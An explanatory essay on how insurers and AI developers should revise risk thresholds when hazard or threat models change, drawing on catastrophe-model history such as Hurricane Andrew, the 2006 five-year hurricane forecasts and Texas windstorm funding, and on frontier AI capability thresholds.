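# How risk thresholds should be revised when the underlying hazard model shifts quickly

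## Risk tolerances, thresholds and the hazard models they rest on

A risk threshold is a limit that an organisation sets on an activity to keep the possible harm within what it, or the society around it, is willing to bear. Insurers, for example, cap how much property they cover on a stretch of coast, and AI developers name levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Both limits depend on an estimate of how a danger turns into harm, and that estimate can change faster than the limit does. When a modelling firm replaces its hurricane model, as RMS did in 2011, or an experiment changes what researchers believe about AI and biological weapons, the old limit may allow much more or much less risk than people agreed to.

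### From tolerance to threshold

Risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation or society is willing to bear, stated as an amount of harm and a likelihood. Risk appetite is the amount of risk the organisation chooses to take within that tolerance. *Insurance Industry Catastrophe Management Practices* gives the example of an insurer whose appetite is a loss of $100 million, which it expects to exceed only once in 100 years.

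Underwriters, who decide which properties an insurer will cover, cannot apply a statement of risk tolerance directly to an application for home insurance. They need a measurable limit, such as a ceiling on the total insured value in a county. This ceiling is an operational threshold, which stands in for the tolerance in daily decisions. A hazard model connects the tolerance to the threshold by estimating how often a source of danger causes harm of each size.

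Suppose the insurer's hazard model puts the once-in-100-years loss at 5% of the value insured in a coastal county. A $2 billion ceiling on insured value then limits that loss to $100 million. If a revised model puts the loss at 8%, the same ceiling allows a loss of $160 million, which is 60% more at the same likelihood, even though nobody decided to take more risk. Lowering the ceiling to $1.25 billion would bring the limit back to $100 million. This adjustment is a recalibration, which changes the operational threshold to match the new hazard model without changing the tolerance.

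### The parts of a catastrophe model

Insurers model hazards with catastrophe models, which simulate disasters and the claims that follow. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018) describes four components that run in sequence. The event set is a database of thousands of simulated storms, floods or earthquakes, each with a probability of occurring and an affected area. For each event, the hazard component calculates local intensity, such as the peak wind speed at every insured address. The vulnerability component converts intensity into damage using a mean damage ratio, the average share of its value that a building of a given type loses at a given wind speed. The financial component then applies the terms of the insurance contract and divides the loss between policyholder, insurer and reinsurer. *Managing Physical Climate Risk* (Golnaraghi, Nunn and colleagues,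 2018) includes the event set in the hazard component and has a separate component for the property's location and characteristics, but the calculation is the same.

A model might simulate a hurricane that has an annual probability of 0.1% and hits a house worth $300,000. If wind of that strength destroys 20% of such a house on average, the damage is $60,000. With a deductible of 2% of the house's value, the standard for hurricane wind in Florida, the owner pays $6,000 and the insurer pays $54,000. The model repeats this calculation for every insured building and every simulated hurricane. Revising any component, such as the frequency of storms or the strength of roofs, therefore changes the insurer's modelled loss.

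From these results come two kinds of figure. Average annual loss (AAL) is the modelled loss per year, averaged over all simulated years:

AAL = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ

Here pᵢ is the annual probability of event i and Lᵢ is the loss it causes. The hurricane above adds 0.001 × $54,000, or $54 a year, to the AAL of that house. To set premiums, insurers start from the AAL and add their expenses and a charge for volatility.

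The exceedance curve gives the probability that a year's losses will reach or exceed a given amount. If a model simulates 10,000 years and ranks them by total loss, the 100th-largest total is the loss with a 1% annual chance. A probable maximum loss (PML) is the loss at one chosen point on this curve. Insurers usually name the point by its return period, the inverse of the annual probability, so a 1-in-250 loss has an annual probability of 0.4%. The phrase misleads people into expecting 250 years between such losses. Karen Clark, a pioneer of catastrophe modelling, said in PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) that executives also commonly mistake their 1-in-100 PML for the cost of a particular "100-year" storm, when it is only a point on a distribution.

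Risks can rank differently by average annual loss (AAL) than by probable maximum loss (PML). In an example from the American Academy of Actuaries, a location in one Florida postal area has an AAL of $98 and a 1-in-250 loss of about $5,025. A location in another area has a lower AAL of $92 but a higher 1-in-250 loss of about $6,025. An insurer that limits its average loss would therefore prefer the second location, but one that limits its extreme loss would not.

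### Reading an exceedance table

The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA), which insures property on the Texas coast against wind and hail, runs four commercial models on the same policies. At the end of November 2025, those policies covered 292,858 structures with a total insured value of $152.4 billion. The losses below, from TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses*, are annual totals in billions of dollars. They exclude storm surge and assume that hurricanes strike at their long-term historical rate.

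| Return period | Annual chance | RMS | Verisk | Impact Forecasting | Cotality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 4% | 2.17 | 2.44 | 1.85 | 1.79 |
| 1 in 50 | 2% | 3.86 | 4.65 | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 6.33 | 7.75 | 5.39 | 5.40 |
| 1 in 250 | 0.4% | 10.53 | 12.25 | 9.17 | 8.72 |
| AAL | – | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Under the RMS model, TWIA has a 2% chance each year of losing $3.86 billion or more. The 1-in-100 loss is 44% higher under Verisk's model than under Impact Forecasting's, for the same buildings on the same terms. The annual chance of losing $5.4 billion or more is 1% under Cotality's model and between 1% and 2% under Verisk's. An insurer with exactly $5.4 billion to pay claims would therefore meet a 1-in-100 tolerance under Cotality's model but not under Verisk's.

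TWIA still needs a single figure, because Texas law ties its minimum funding to a PML. A TWIA committee recommended giving the models with the highest and lowest PMLs a weight of 20% each and the other two 30% each. Applied to the 1-in-50 row, these weights give $3.74 billion, the blended figure in a filing with the Texas Department of Insurance. Adding 15% for the cost of handling claims brings the total to $4.3 billion, which TWIA (2026) adopted for that year's storm season. About $2 billion comes from sources set out in statute. TWIA planned to cover the rest with reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy against very large losses) and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens.

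### Hurricane Andrew and the turn to simulation

Catastrophe models were on sale for years before most insurers took them seriously. Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987, and by 1992 its model showed that a major hurricane at Miami could cost insurers more than $30 billion. But the industry still used rules of thumb. Clark recalled that companies estimated their possible losses from the premiums they collected, and took $7 billion as the market's probable maximum loss (PML) for a hurricane anywhere on the coast. Insurers had once stuck pins in maps to avoid covering too many buildings in one place, but Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, say the practice had largely lapsed by the 1960s and 1970s because it took time and large losses were rare.

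Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on 24 August 1992. Within hours, AIR estimated the insured loss at around $13 billion, though accounts of the estimate differ. Churney and Ma write that losses could reach "as high as" that sum, while Clark writes that they could exceed it. Three weeks later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992) still put the loss at $7.8 billion. The final figure was $15.5 billion.

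AIR's estimate was about 16% too low and far better than the alternatives, but it tested only part of the model. Because the storm had already struck, the result supports the components that turn wind into damage and damage into claims. It provides little evidence about how often such storms arrive, which a 1-in-100 loss depends on. Clark had to argue about frequency from history. *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) pointed out that Andrew's maximum winds nearly matched those of Hurricane Hugo, which had struck South Carolina three years earlier and cost insurers about $4 billion. The difference was that Andrew hit a much more populated area, and Clark expected losses of that size to become more frequent.

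Counts of failed insurers vary depending on which failures are included. Lecomte and Gahagan (1998), in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*, attribute nine insolvencies directly to the storm. A tenth company failed because of charges levied on the surviving insurers by Florida's guaranty fund, which pays claims owed by insolvent insurers. Churney and Ma count 11, and Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites an industry tally of at least 16 for 1992 and 1993 combined.

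The surviving companies changed their limits quickly. By early 1993, 39 insurers planned to cancel or not renew 844,433 Florida policies, and Lecomte and Gahagan list new results from catastrophe models among the reasons. The legislature responded that May with a 180-day ban on cancelling residential policies to avoid hurricane risk, according to the Florida Senate's *Whether Florida's Insurance Laws are Adequate* (2000). Rating agencies, which grade insurers' ability to pay claims, also began using the models. By 2000, A.M. Best required an insurer to have enough capital and reinsurance to cover its 1-in-100 PML before it would give a satisfactory rating. The modelling firms had substantially raised their loss estimates, largely because of what Andrew had cost, so the same rule, "cover the 1-in-100 loss", required more money as the models changed.

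### Capability thresholds and threat models

Since 2023, companies that train the most capable AI models have built a similar chain through frontier safety frameworks, which are their published policies on severe risks. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed, and state what follows when a model reaches one. The research organisation METR introduced the idea, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies. Nine of the policies include capability thresholds, most commonly for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for the automation of AI research.

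AI developers use a threat model as their hazard model, describing a plausible pathway from an AI system's abilities to catastrophic harm. They set thresholds by working backwards from the harm. Google DeepMind, for instance, identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then defines each threshold as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. Thresholds are usually described in words. One of Anthropic's is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of mass casualties. Developers can't measure that ability directly, so they rely on tests, and a test score becomes the threshold they apply in practice.

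A threat model of this kind describes a route to harm but, unlike a catastrophe model, has no catalogue of events with annual probabilities, so it yields no exceedance curve for reading off a 1-in-100 outcome. The tolerance is also unquantified. Anthropic says it aims to reduce risk to "acceptable levels", without specifying an amount or likelihood. A developer that revises its threat model can therefore say that an old test score now indicates more or less danger, but it cannot repeat the insurer's calculation that $2 billion should become $1.25 billion.

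### Three changes that look alike

A published limit can change because of a new estimate of the hazard, a better operational threshold for the same tolerance, or a change in the tolerance itself. Outsiders may see only the new number, not the reason for it. New science can justify a new hazard estimate, but raising the tolerance is a decision to accept more harm, and experiments can't settle whether to do that.

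Cotality updated its hazard estimate between TWIA's 2025 and 2026 calculations, replacing version 23 of its model with version 25. TWIA's insured value grew by 12.1% over the year, but its 1-in-100 loss under Cotality's model fell by 2.6%. Impact Forecasting kept the same model version, and TWIA's 1-in-100 loss under that model rose by 8.6%. If growth alone would have raised Cotality's figure by about as much, the new version cut the estimated loss by roughly 10%. A new version can also change some outputs more than others. With Verisk's new version, TWIA's average annual loss rose by 20.2% and its 1-in-100 loss by only 7.9%, so the size of the change depends on which output an insurer uses for its limit.

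An AI developer's threat model might assume that novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they lack written guidance. If experiments then showed that most of them fail because they lack laboratory skill, good written advice from an AI model would lead to less harm than the developer had assumed. A threshold based on the quality of that advice would then be stricter than the tolerance requires, even though the AI model had not changed. It would be too lax if experiments instead showed that the advice led to more harm than assumed.

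An insurer can also improve an operational threshold without changing its hazard estimate or its willingness to bear losses. In Clark's Texas example, the traditional models put the industry's 1-in-100 PML at around $40 billion. The coast is thinly populated except around Galveston and Houston, and a 100-year hurricane that made landfall at the worst point could cost more than $150 billion. The two figures, which come from a comparison using a method Clark's firm sells, are compatible because a hurricane of that strength at that particular spot is rarer than one in 100 years. But an insurer that watches only its PML can build up a concentration of policies around Houston without noticing. Adding a limit on the loss from a 100-year hurricane at each point on the coast would expose that concentration.

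The AI counterpart is switching to a better test for the same capability threshold. Anthropic's evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions, and uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. A developer that had relied on question scores might switch to uplift trials because they measure the help described in the threshold more directly. Some models that passed the old test would then fail the new one, or the reverse, even though the developer had not changed its hazard model or the harm it would accept.

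In 2025, the Texas Legislature changed the tolerance itself. A Senate amendment lowered the standard for TWIA's funding from a 1-in-100 year to a 1-in-50 year. *TWIA's 2026 reinsurance requirement could decline significantly as Texas eases funding rules* (Wells, 2025) puts the required funding for 2025 at $6.227 billion. For 2026 it was $4.3 billion, 31% less, even though three of the four models showed a higher 1-in-100 loss than a year earlier. Under the old standard, the 2026 model weights and the 15% for claims handling would give about $7.1 billion. Part of the rise from $6.227 billion to that figure arises because the board had left Verisk's model, the highest of the four, out of its 2025 calculation, according to the previous edition of TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses*. The fall to $4.3 billion came from the legislature's decision to accept a shortfall in up to 2% of years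 instead of 1%.

The tolerance in an AI framework could change just as quietly. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose OpenAI replaced 2021 with the current year and left the rest of the text, the threat model and the tests unchanged. A new model would then cross the threshold only if it gave meaningful help beyond what earlier AI models already gave, so a series of small steps could raise the total danger well above its 2021 level without any one model crossing it.

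## Judging a revised model: the five-year hurricane forecasts of 2006

An insurer that recalibrates a limit assumes that the new hazard estimate is better than the old one. In 2006 the three main catastrophe modelling firms, AIR, EQECAT and RMS, forecast that average annual hurricane losses over the next five years would be 35% to 40% above the long-term level. Some reinsurers were charging for the increase months before the new models went on sale. Few hurricanes then reached the United States, and insured losses from 2006 to 2010 were less than a third of the long-term average. Five years of weather is limited evidence that the forecasts were wrong, but in 2006 anyone who checked the revision before using it could already have found several reasons to doubt it.

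### Checks before acting on a revision

A new version of a catastrophe model usually changes several things at once. RMS's 2006 release assumed more hurricanes, but Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006) reported that it also revised the vulnerability component and the allowance for rising costs after a large disaster. An insurer can separate the causes by making one change at a time, including any fix the vendor has made to a programming error, and running the same policies through the model after each step. Suppose its average annual loss is $100 million under the old version. Correcting its own records of addresses and building types brings the figure to $110 million, the new damage estimates bring it to $132 million, and the new hurricane frequencies bring it to $185 million. The modelled loss has risen by 85%,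 but the forecast of more hurricanes accounts only for the last step, a rise of 40%.

The evidence behind each step can differ greatly in quality. The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 left insurers with many claims, from which engineers could learn how roofs and walls fail, but added only two years of data on how often hurricanes arrive. Insurers can correct mistakes in their own records without any new science. In *Hazardous simulations*, a history of the episode that draws on 27 interviews, Gray (2021) reports that poor records of the insured buildings made models miss 30% to 60% of the losses in some coastal counties.

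Insurers can also run past storms through a model and compare the results with the claims they paid. Claims Journal's *Computer Models Reassess Fla. Hurricane Risk Following Busy 2004 Season* (2005) describes a model that put the losses of Citizens, Florida's state-run insurer, from Hurricane Charley in Lee County at $799 million. Six months after the storm, Citizens had paid only $154 million. Late claims might explain part of that gap. As with AIR's estimate for Hurricane Andrew, even a perfect match would not have tested the model's frequency component.

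Comparing models gives some idea of how much the specialists disagree. In the versions that vendors submitted to Florida's review commission in 2005, the state's average hurricane losses ranged from $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion, so the vendors already differed by more than the 40% they were about to add. Pielke, Dowton and colleagues note in *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* that the rating agency Moody's compared models in this way in the 1990s. It also examined the historical data, varied the parameters to see how much the results changed, and read the modellers' résumés.

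An insurer then has to decide whether the new information is "better enough" to justify a change, as AIR Worldwide's *Model Change* (2010) puts it. Working out how large a change the new data alone could support helps with this decision. *Managing Catastrophe Model Change*, from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, points out that two more years of data generally make little difference to a frequency estimate that goes back to 1900. If a coast averaged 1.7 hurricane landfalls a year for 104 years and then had two years with six landfalls each, the average would rise to 1.78, or by about 5%. The 40% increase could not have come from counting storms and depended on a theory that the long-term average was no longer a good guide to the next five years. Insurers therefore needed to check that theory.

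### How the firms made their forecasts

The theory had scientific support. *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007) gives an average of 3.9 major Atlantic hurricanes (those with winds above 111 miles per hour) a year since 1995, against 2.7 from 1950 to 2006. Hurricane researchers had argued in 2001 that activity rises and falls over decades and that the current high would last another 10 to 40 years. In 2005 Kerry Emanuel, a climate scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, linked warming seas to more destructive storms. If either view was right, an average that included the quiet 1970s and 1980s would underestimate activity in the near future. The argument became urgent after the 2004 and 2005 seasons cost insurers more than $80 billion.

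But insurers lose money mainly on hurricanes that reach land, and the evidence for an increase in those was much thinner. Lonfat and co-authors, all RMS employees, acknowledged that the increase in major hurricanes from 1995 to 2003 had not led to more of them striking the US coast. Landfalls increased in 2004 and 2005.

RMS chose a five-year horizon partly for business reasons. Single-season forecasts vary too much for contracts that insurers negotiate the winter before, and forecasts for 10 or 20 years had proved less accurate. Five years is also close to the average length of an El Niño cycle. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes, and its effects partly cancel out over a full cycle.

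AIR forecast sea-surface temperatures for the next five years, then used the statistical relationship between unusually warm water and regional hurricane risk to estimate losses. Its nationwide loss estimate rose by 40%, and EQECAT's rose by between 35% and 37%.

RMS used expert elicitation, a formal way of collecting specialists' judgements when data are scarce. In October 2005 it brought four scientists together in Bermuda: Emanuel, Jim Elsner of Florida State University, Tom Knutson of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and Mark Saunders of University College London. RMS asked them how many hurricanes to expect in the Atlantic, on the US coast and in the Caribbean over five years, and how long the high activity would last. Lonfat and colleagues describe a method in which a neutral facilitator runs the discussion to capture the range of scientific opinion, without forcing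 agreement on one model.

*Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010), a Sarasota Herald-Tribune investigation, describes a less orderly meeting. The four scientists produced four different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. This raised the expected number of major hurricanes striking the United States from 0.63 to 0.90 a year, an increase of 43%. RMS's own paper puts the increase in US activity at 20% to 35%, depending on storm intensity. Elsner told the Herald-Tribune that "we were just winging it", although an RMS spokeswoman later told The Royal Gazette that she understood Elsner felt the Herald-Tribune had exaggerated his concerns. By 2010 Elsner and Emanuel no longer supported the estimates, while Knutson said he would give the same assessment again.

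Elsner had also wanted to discuss where the storms would go. His research suggested that activity was due to shift north towards the Carolinas, but by his account the facilitator said there was no time. RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida. That choice mattered as much as the national total to an insurer setting limits county by county.

AIR and RMS both arrived at 40%, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be. Emanuel and Elsner had also reviewed AIR's method, and both firms drew on the same short record of landfalls.

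RMS researchers soon found the same weakness in the data. In *Predicting basin and landfalling hurricane numbers from sea surface temperature*, Jewson, Binter and colleagues set out a method that predicts sea temperature, then the number of Atlantic hurricanes, and then the number of US landfalls. The second step worked well because warm years clearly had more Atlantic hurricanes, with a correlation of 0.56 for 1900 to 2005. In *Statistical Modelling of the Relationship Between Main Development Region Sea Surface Temperature*, Binter, Jewson and Khare found a correlation of only 0.16 between sea temperature and landfalls over the same period. None of their temperature-based models predicted intense landfalls significantly better than a constant rate did.

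A real effect could still have gone undetected. In *Correlations between hurricane numbers and sea surface temperature*, Laepple, Bellone and colleagues simulated thousands of hurricane records in which warm water produced more storms and each storm had a 25% chance of reaching land. A standard statistical test missed the effect on landfalls 52% of the time with 50 years of data and 7% of the time with 135 years. The weak correlation therefore did not prove that warm seas leave landfalls unchanged, but it gave an insurer little help in choosing between a 10% increase and a 40% one.

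The firms disagreed about how to use their forecasts. RMS recommended its five-year view for all standard uses, by insurers, reinsurers, rating agencies and regulators. AIR Worldwide's *White Paper Cautions Against Over-reliance on Near-term View of Hurricane Risk* (2006) told clients to use the new figures only to see how sensitive their results were. It said AIR's standard model, built on more than 100 years of data, was "still the most credible".

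### Effects on premiums and capital

The rating agency A.M. Best sided with RMS. In December 2005, five months before the model's release, it said it would test whether insurers could survive back-to-back 100-year hurricanes as calculated with the five-year rates. St. John reports that the industry would have needed another $82 billion to pass. That sum overstates the cost of the forecast alone, because it also reflects the severity of the test. RMS calculated that its model raised the expected cost of a major US hurricane by $55 billion.

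Reinsurers also acted before the model was finished. They and some insurers used figures from RMS's promotional material to raise their loss estimates by 30% to 40%, and by January 2006 at least six reinsurers were pricing contracts on the new numbers. State Farm added $1.5 billion to its estimate of potential hurricane losses as a "frequency adjustment". It then had to buy more reinsurance, and its Florida customers paid 47% more. Florida's review commission never accepted the five-year view for setting home insurance rates, but the forecast still affected homeowners through the price of reinsurance.

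It is hard to say how much of the price rise came from the forecast. According to the wider series collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Paige St. John*, the average price of reinsurance in Florida rose from $9.90 to $20 per $100 of exposure in 2006, and more than 300,000 families lost their private cover. A 40% increase in expected losses doesn't explain a doubling of the price. Hurricane Katrina had depleted reinsurers' capital, new investors wanted high returns, and several reinsurers deliberately sold less cover in the hope of better terms later in the year. "We held back capacity," the chairman of Axis Capital told analysts. Bermuda's reinsurers lost $2.1 billion in 2005 and made $11.6 billion in 2006. St. John acknowledges that homeowners would have paid more even without a new model, though the forecast gave sellers a scientific reason for charging higher prices.

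### The forecasts and the losses

Karen Clark reviewed the forecasts after the 2008, 2009 and 2010 seasons. She was AIR's chief executive when it issued its own five-year forecast, but she left before the first review to start Karen Clark & Company, which sells risk management products and advises insurers on using catastrophe models. Doubts about the big vendors' models were good for her new business. However, she had urged caution about five-year forecasts while still at AIR, and anyone can check the arithmetic in her reviews.

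Clark assumed a long-term average of $10 billion a year in insured hurricane losses and added each firm's percentage increase. The totals below, in billions of dollars, come from her article for the Society of Actuaries (2009) and from coverage of the later reviews in PropertyCasualty360 (2010) and Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*.

| Period | Long-term average | AIR | EQECAT | RMS | Actual |
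|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | 30 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 13.3 |
| 2006–2009 | 40 | 48.8 | 54.5 | 54.6 | 13.3 |
| 2006–2010 | 50 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 15.2 |

Nearly all the losses came in 2008. The Atlantic was slightly more active than average, with 19 hurricanes from 2006 to 2008 against a long-term average of 17.7 for three years. In 2010 it produced 12, none of which made landfall in the United States, according to WeatherWatch's *2010 Atlantic hurricanes lots of bark fortunately no bite*. The theory was reasonably accurate about hurricane activity in the Atlantic but not about how much of it would reach the coast.

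All three firms objected to the comparison. RMS told PropertyCasualty360 that its model estimated an average over many possible five-year periods and did not predict the number of landfalls in one of them. AIR said it had never meant its revised figures as a forecast of particular seasons. EQECAT's David Smith said the result depended on the starting year, since US hurricane losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010. The second figure is above the $12 billion to $13 billion that the models implied.

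Smith was right that a few storms can swing the average, but the 2004 and 2005 seasons had prompted the forecasts, so counting them as a test uses the same evidence twice. If only the average over many five-year periods counts, as RMS replied, a fair test would take decades, and insurers were paying for the forecast every year. Roger Pielke, an environmental scientist at the University of Colorado, had pressed RMS on this after two quiet seasons. In *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation* (Pielke 2007), RMS's chief research officer, Robert Muir-Wood, answered that two years were too few to draw a scientific conclusion. Pielke then asked whether RMS still stood by its forecast of losses 40% above average for 2006 to 2010.

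In 2007 AIR dropped the five-year temperature forecast and based its estimate on past years in which the Atlantic was warm, which cut the increase from 40% to 16%. According to Gray, AIR's scientists had concluded that each step from warm water to landfall added too much uncertainty. EQECAT made only minor adjustments.

RMS kept its increase longer. A second panel, of seven scientists, left the forecast almost unchanged in October 2006, according to Insurance Journal's *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011* (2006). In December 2007 RMS confirmed the 40% increase for 2008 to 2012. In October 2008 it asked seven experts to rank 39 forecasting models by dividing 30 tokens among them. Their choices lowered the expected number of major landfalls from 0.90 to 0.80 a year, which removed more than a third of the original increase, and in 2009 RMS lowered its loss estimate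 to 25% above average. Pielke, who was one of the seven, later ranked the same models with a random number generator and got nearly the same answer, so the result apparently depended mostly on which models RMS had included.

By autumn 2010 RMS had removed the experts from the process, but it continued to make five-year forecasts. *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* (Waters, 2021) describes the company's forecast for 2021 to 2025, which combines 13 statistical models, weighted by how well each reproduces past landfalls. RMS lets clients choose between this forecast and the long-term average.

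### How long experience takes to settle the dispute

Hurricane landfalls are so rare that even a large change in their frequency takes decades to show up. Suppose the long-term rate is 1.7 a year, the figure Clark used, and someone claims that it has risen by 40%, to 2.38. A reasonable test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and should detect the increase 80% of the time if it is real. If landfalls occur independently of one another, the number of years needed is approximately:

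T = [(1.645 × √λ₀ + 0.842 × √λ₁) / (λ₁ − λ₀)]²

Here λ₀ is the old annual rate and λ₁ is the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 1.7 and 2.38, T is about 26 years.

Five years is far less than that. The expected number of landfalls in five years is 8.5 at the old rate and 11.9 at the new one. Ruling out the old rate at the 5% level would take at least 15 landfalls, and even if the 40% rise were real, a five-year period would have that many only about 22% of the time.

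The wait is longer for rarer events. For major hurricanes, which cause most of the damage, detecting RMS's increase from 0.63 to 0.90 a year would take about 61 years. For an event with a 1% annual chance, detecting a 40% increase would take about 4,400 years. Many insurers set their limits by the 1-in-100 loss, so they will never learn from their own experience whether a revision of that size was right. Hurricanes also tend to cluster in active years, which makes the real waits longer. Losses vary even more than storm counts, because one storm that hits Miami can cause more damage than a decade of smaller ones.

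### What five quiet years can show about overcorrection

No major hurricane struck the United States from 2006 to 2010. The chance of such a gap is 4.3% at the long-term rate of 0.63 a year and 1.1% at RMS's rate of 0.90, so the gap was about four times as likely under the long-term rate. Someone who had considered the two rates equally plausible in 2006 should have ended 2010 about 80% confident in the long-term rate. That is a substantial change, but it does not refute RMS's rate. The bunching of storms also weakens the evidence, because it makes long gaps less surprising under either rate.

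The quiet years provide even less evidence about a smaller increase. Lonfat and colleagues give an average of 2.2 landfalls a year for the 12 years to 2006, or about 26 in all, and only four followed in the next four years. That makes roughly 30 landfalls in the 16 years from 1995, or 1.9 a year, which is 12% above Clark's long-term figure. Chance could easily produce that difference, but it is also consistent with a modest real increase.

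Whether insurers overcorrected depends on what they could have known when they acted. In the spring of 2006, they could have learned that the evidence for more landfalls came mainly from two seasons and that one leading vendor advised against replacing its standard model. The evidence was a good reason to test whether they could survive losses 40% higher, but a much weaker reason to build that increase into every price and capital requirement.

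Pielke (2011), in *Hurricane Damage Risk and Predictions*, recommends starting from the historical record and calling any departure from it a hedge. An insurer could still hold extra capital, but its managers would have to justify it as caution, not as settled science. The proposal's weakness is that the long-term average is also a forecast, since it assumes that the climate of the past century will continue. Even so, labelling the departure would have made it easier to see who had chosen the extra caution and to reverse that choice later.

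The industry was slow to reverse the increase. RMS described the panel's lower result in December 2008 as "consistent" with earlier findings and gave clients the reduced numbers only in April 2009, too late for many of that year's reinsurance contracts. RMS denied having promoted the increase and played down the cut. When the lower figures arrived, many underwriters didn't use them. John DeMartini, a reinsurance broker at Towers Watson, told St. John that underwriters had been quick to adopt the five-year view when it raised losses but "didn't commit to sticking with it through reductions". This uneven response is better evidence of overcorrection than the shortfall in hurricanes, because it doesn't depend on the weather. If insurers adopt increases early and reductions late, their limits will on average be stricter than their risk tolerance requires, even if the forecasts are too high no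 more often than they are too low.

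## How far to move the threshold

Suppose an insurer has a surplus (assets minus liabilities) of $1,000 million. Its board will accept a 1-in-250 loss of up to 25% of the surplus, or $250 million. The probable maximum loss (PML) at that return period is $240 million, just within the limit. A new version of the insurer's catastrophe model then raises the PML for the same policies to $360 million. The insurer has checked the new version and found no reason to reject it, but it still has to decide how much of the $120 million increase to act on and what to change.

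Real insurers state tolerances in this form. Arch (2025), an insurer and reinsurer, aims to keep its 1-in-250 loss from a catastrophe in any one region to about 25% of its tangible equity, a measure similar to surplus. Its largest such loss, from a windstorm in south-east Florida, is estimated at $1.9 billion, or about 8% of that equity. That estimate could nearly triple before Arch reached its limit, whereas the insurer in the example has only $10 million to spare.

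### Four responses to a higher estimate

If the insurer does nothing, it runs more risk than its board agreed to. How much more depends on the shape of the exceedance curve. Suppose large losses follow a Pareto tail, which means that the annual chance of losing at least x is proportional to 1/x^α. With an exponent α of 1.5, a loss twice as large is 2.8 times rarer. Under the new model, the annual chance of losing $240 million or more is:

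0.4% × (360 / 240)^1.5 = 0.735%

The old 1-in-250 loss is now about a 1-in-136 loss, which makes it nearly twice as likely. The $250 million limit has become a 1-in-145 loss. A higher exponent makes the change larger. Between the 1-in-100 and 1-in-250 losses, the four models that the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association runs imply exponents of about 1.7 to 2.0. With exponents in that range, the old 1-in-250 loss would become a 1-in-124 to 1-in-111 loss.

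The insurer can cut its exposure, buy reinsurance, raise more capital or raise the tolerance. The table shows the result of each under the new model, which has a Pareto exponent of 1.5. The exact cut in exposure is 30.6%.

| Response | 1-in-250 loss ($m) | Surplus ($m) | 1-in-250 loss as share of surplus | 1-in-500 loss as share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut exposure by 31% | 250 | 1,000 | 25% | 40% |
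| Buy $110m of reinsurance | 250 | 1,000 | 25% | 46% |
| Raise surplus to $1,440m | 360 | 1,440 | 25% | 40% |
| Raise tolerance to 36% | 360 | 1,000 | 36% | 57% |

The insurer can keep its tolerance by either cutting exposure or buying reinsurance. Reinsurance protects less against rarer events, because it pays only for losses between $250 million and $360 million and the insurer bears everything above that. Cutting exposure reduces losses of every size if the insurer cuts evenly. If it drops 31% of its policies but keeps those in the most dangerous places, the PML will fall by less than 31%.

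Raising the surplus keeps the tolerance if the board cares about the share of capital at risk, for example because it wants enough left after a disaster to stay in business, but breaks it if the owners meant that they would not lose more than $250 million. The statement of tolerance should therefore make clear which they meant. Lifting the limit to 36% abandons the tolerance on either reading, because 36% is the new PML divided by the old surplus, so the insurer has changed its limit to fit the risk it already had.

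Raising capital is also expensive. If investors want 10% a year, an extra $440 million costs $44 million annually, though it protects against every other kind of loss too. Under the new model, the $110 million of reinsurance would pay out about $0.6 million a year on average. Investors in hurricane catastrophe bonds traditionally wanted an annual return of twice the expected loss plus 5% of the sum at risk, according to Nakada's *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (2011). At that price, the reinsurance would cost just under $7 million a year.

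### Weighting the old estimate against the new one

These calculations assume the $360 million estimate is correct. If the insurer thinks the true figure lies between the two estimates, it can use a weighted average. Equal weights give a PML of $300 million, and cutting exposure by 17% brings that back to $250 million. The result depends heavily on the weights, so the insurer needs a reason for choosing them.

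Actuaries have a method for a similar problem, called credibility theory. It combines a policyholder's own claims with the average for a wider group:

estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × group average

The weight Z equals n / (n + c), where n is the number of years of claims. The constant c is the year-to-year variance of a typical policyholder's claims divided by the variance between policyholders' true averages. In an example from the textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), c is 2.89 and a policyholder's claims have averaged 1,000 a year for five years, against a group average of 1,500. Z is 5 / 7.89, or 0.63, and the estimate is 1,185. If claims were more erratic, c would be larger and the estimate would stay closer to 1,500.

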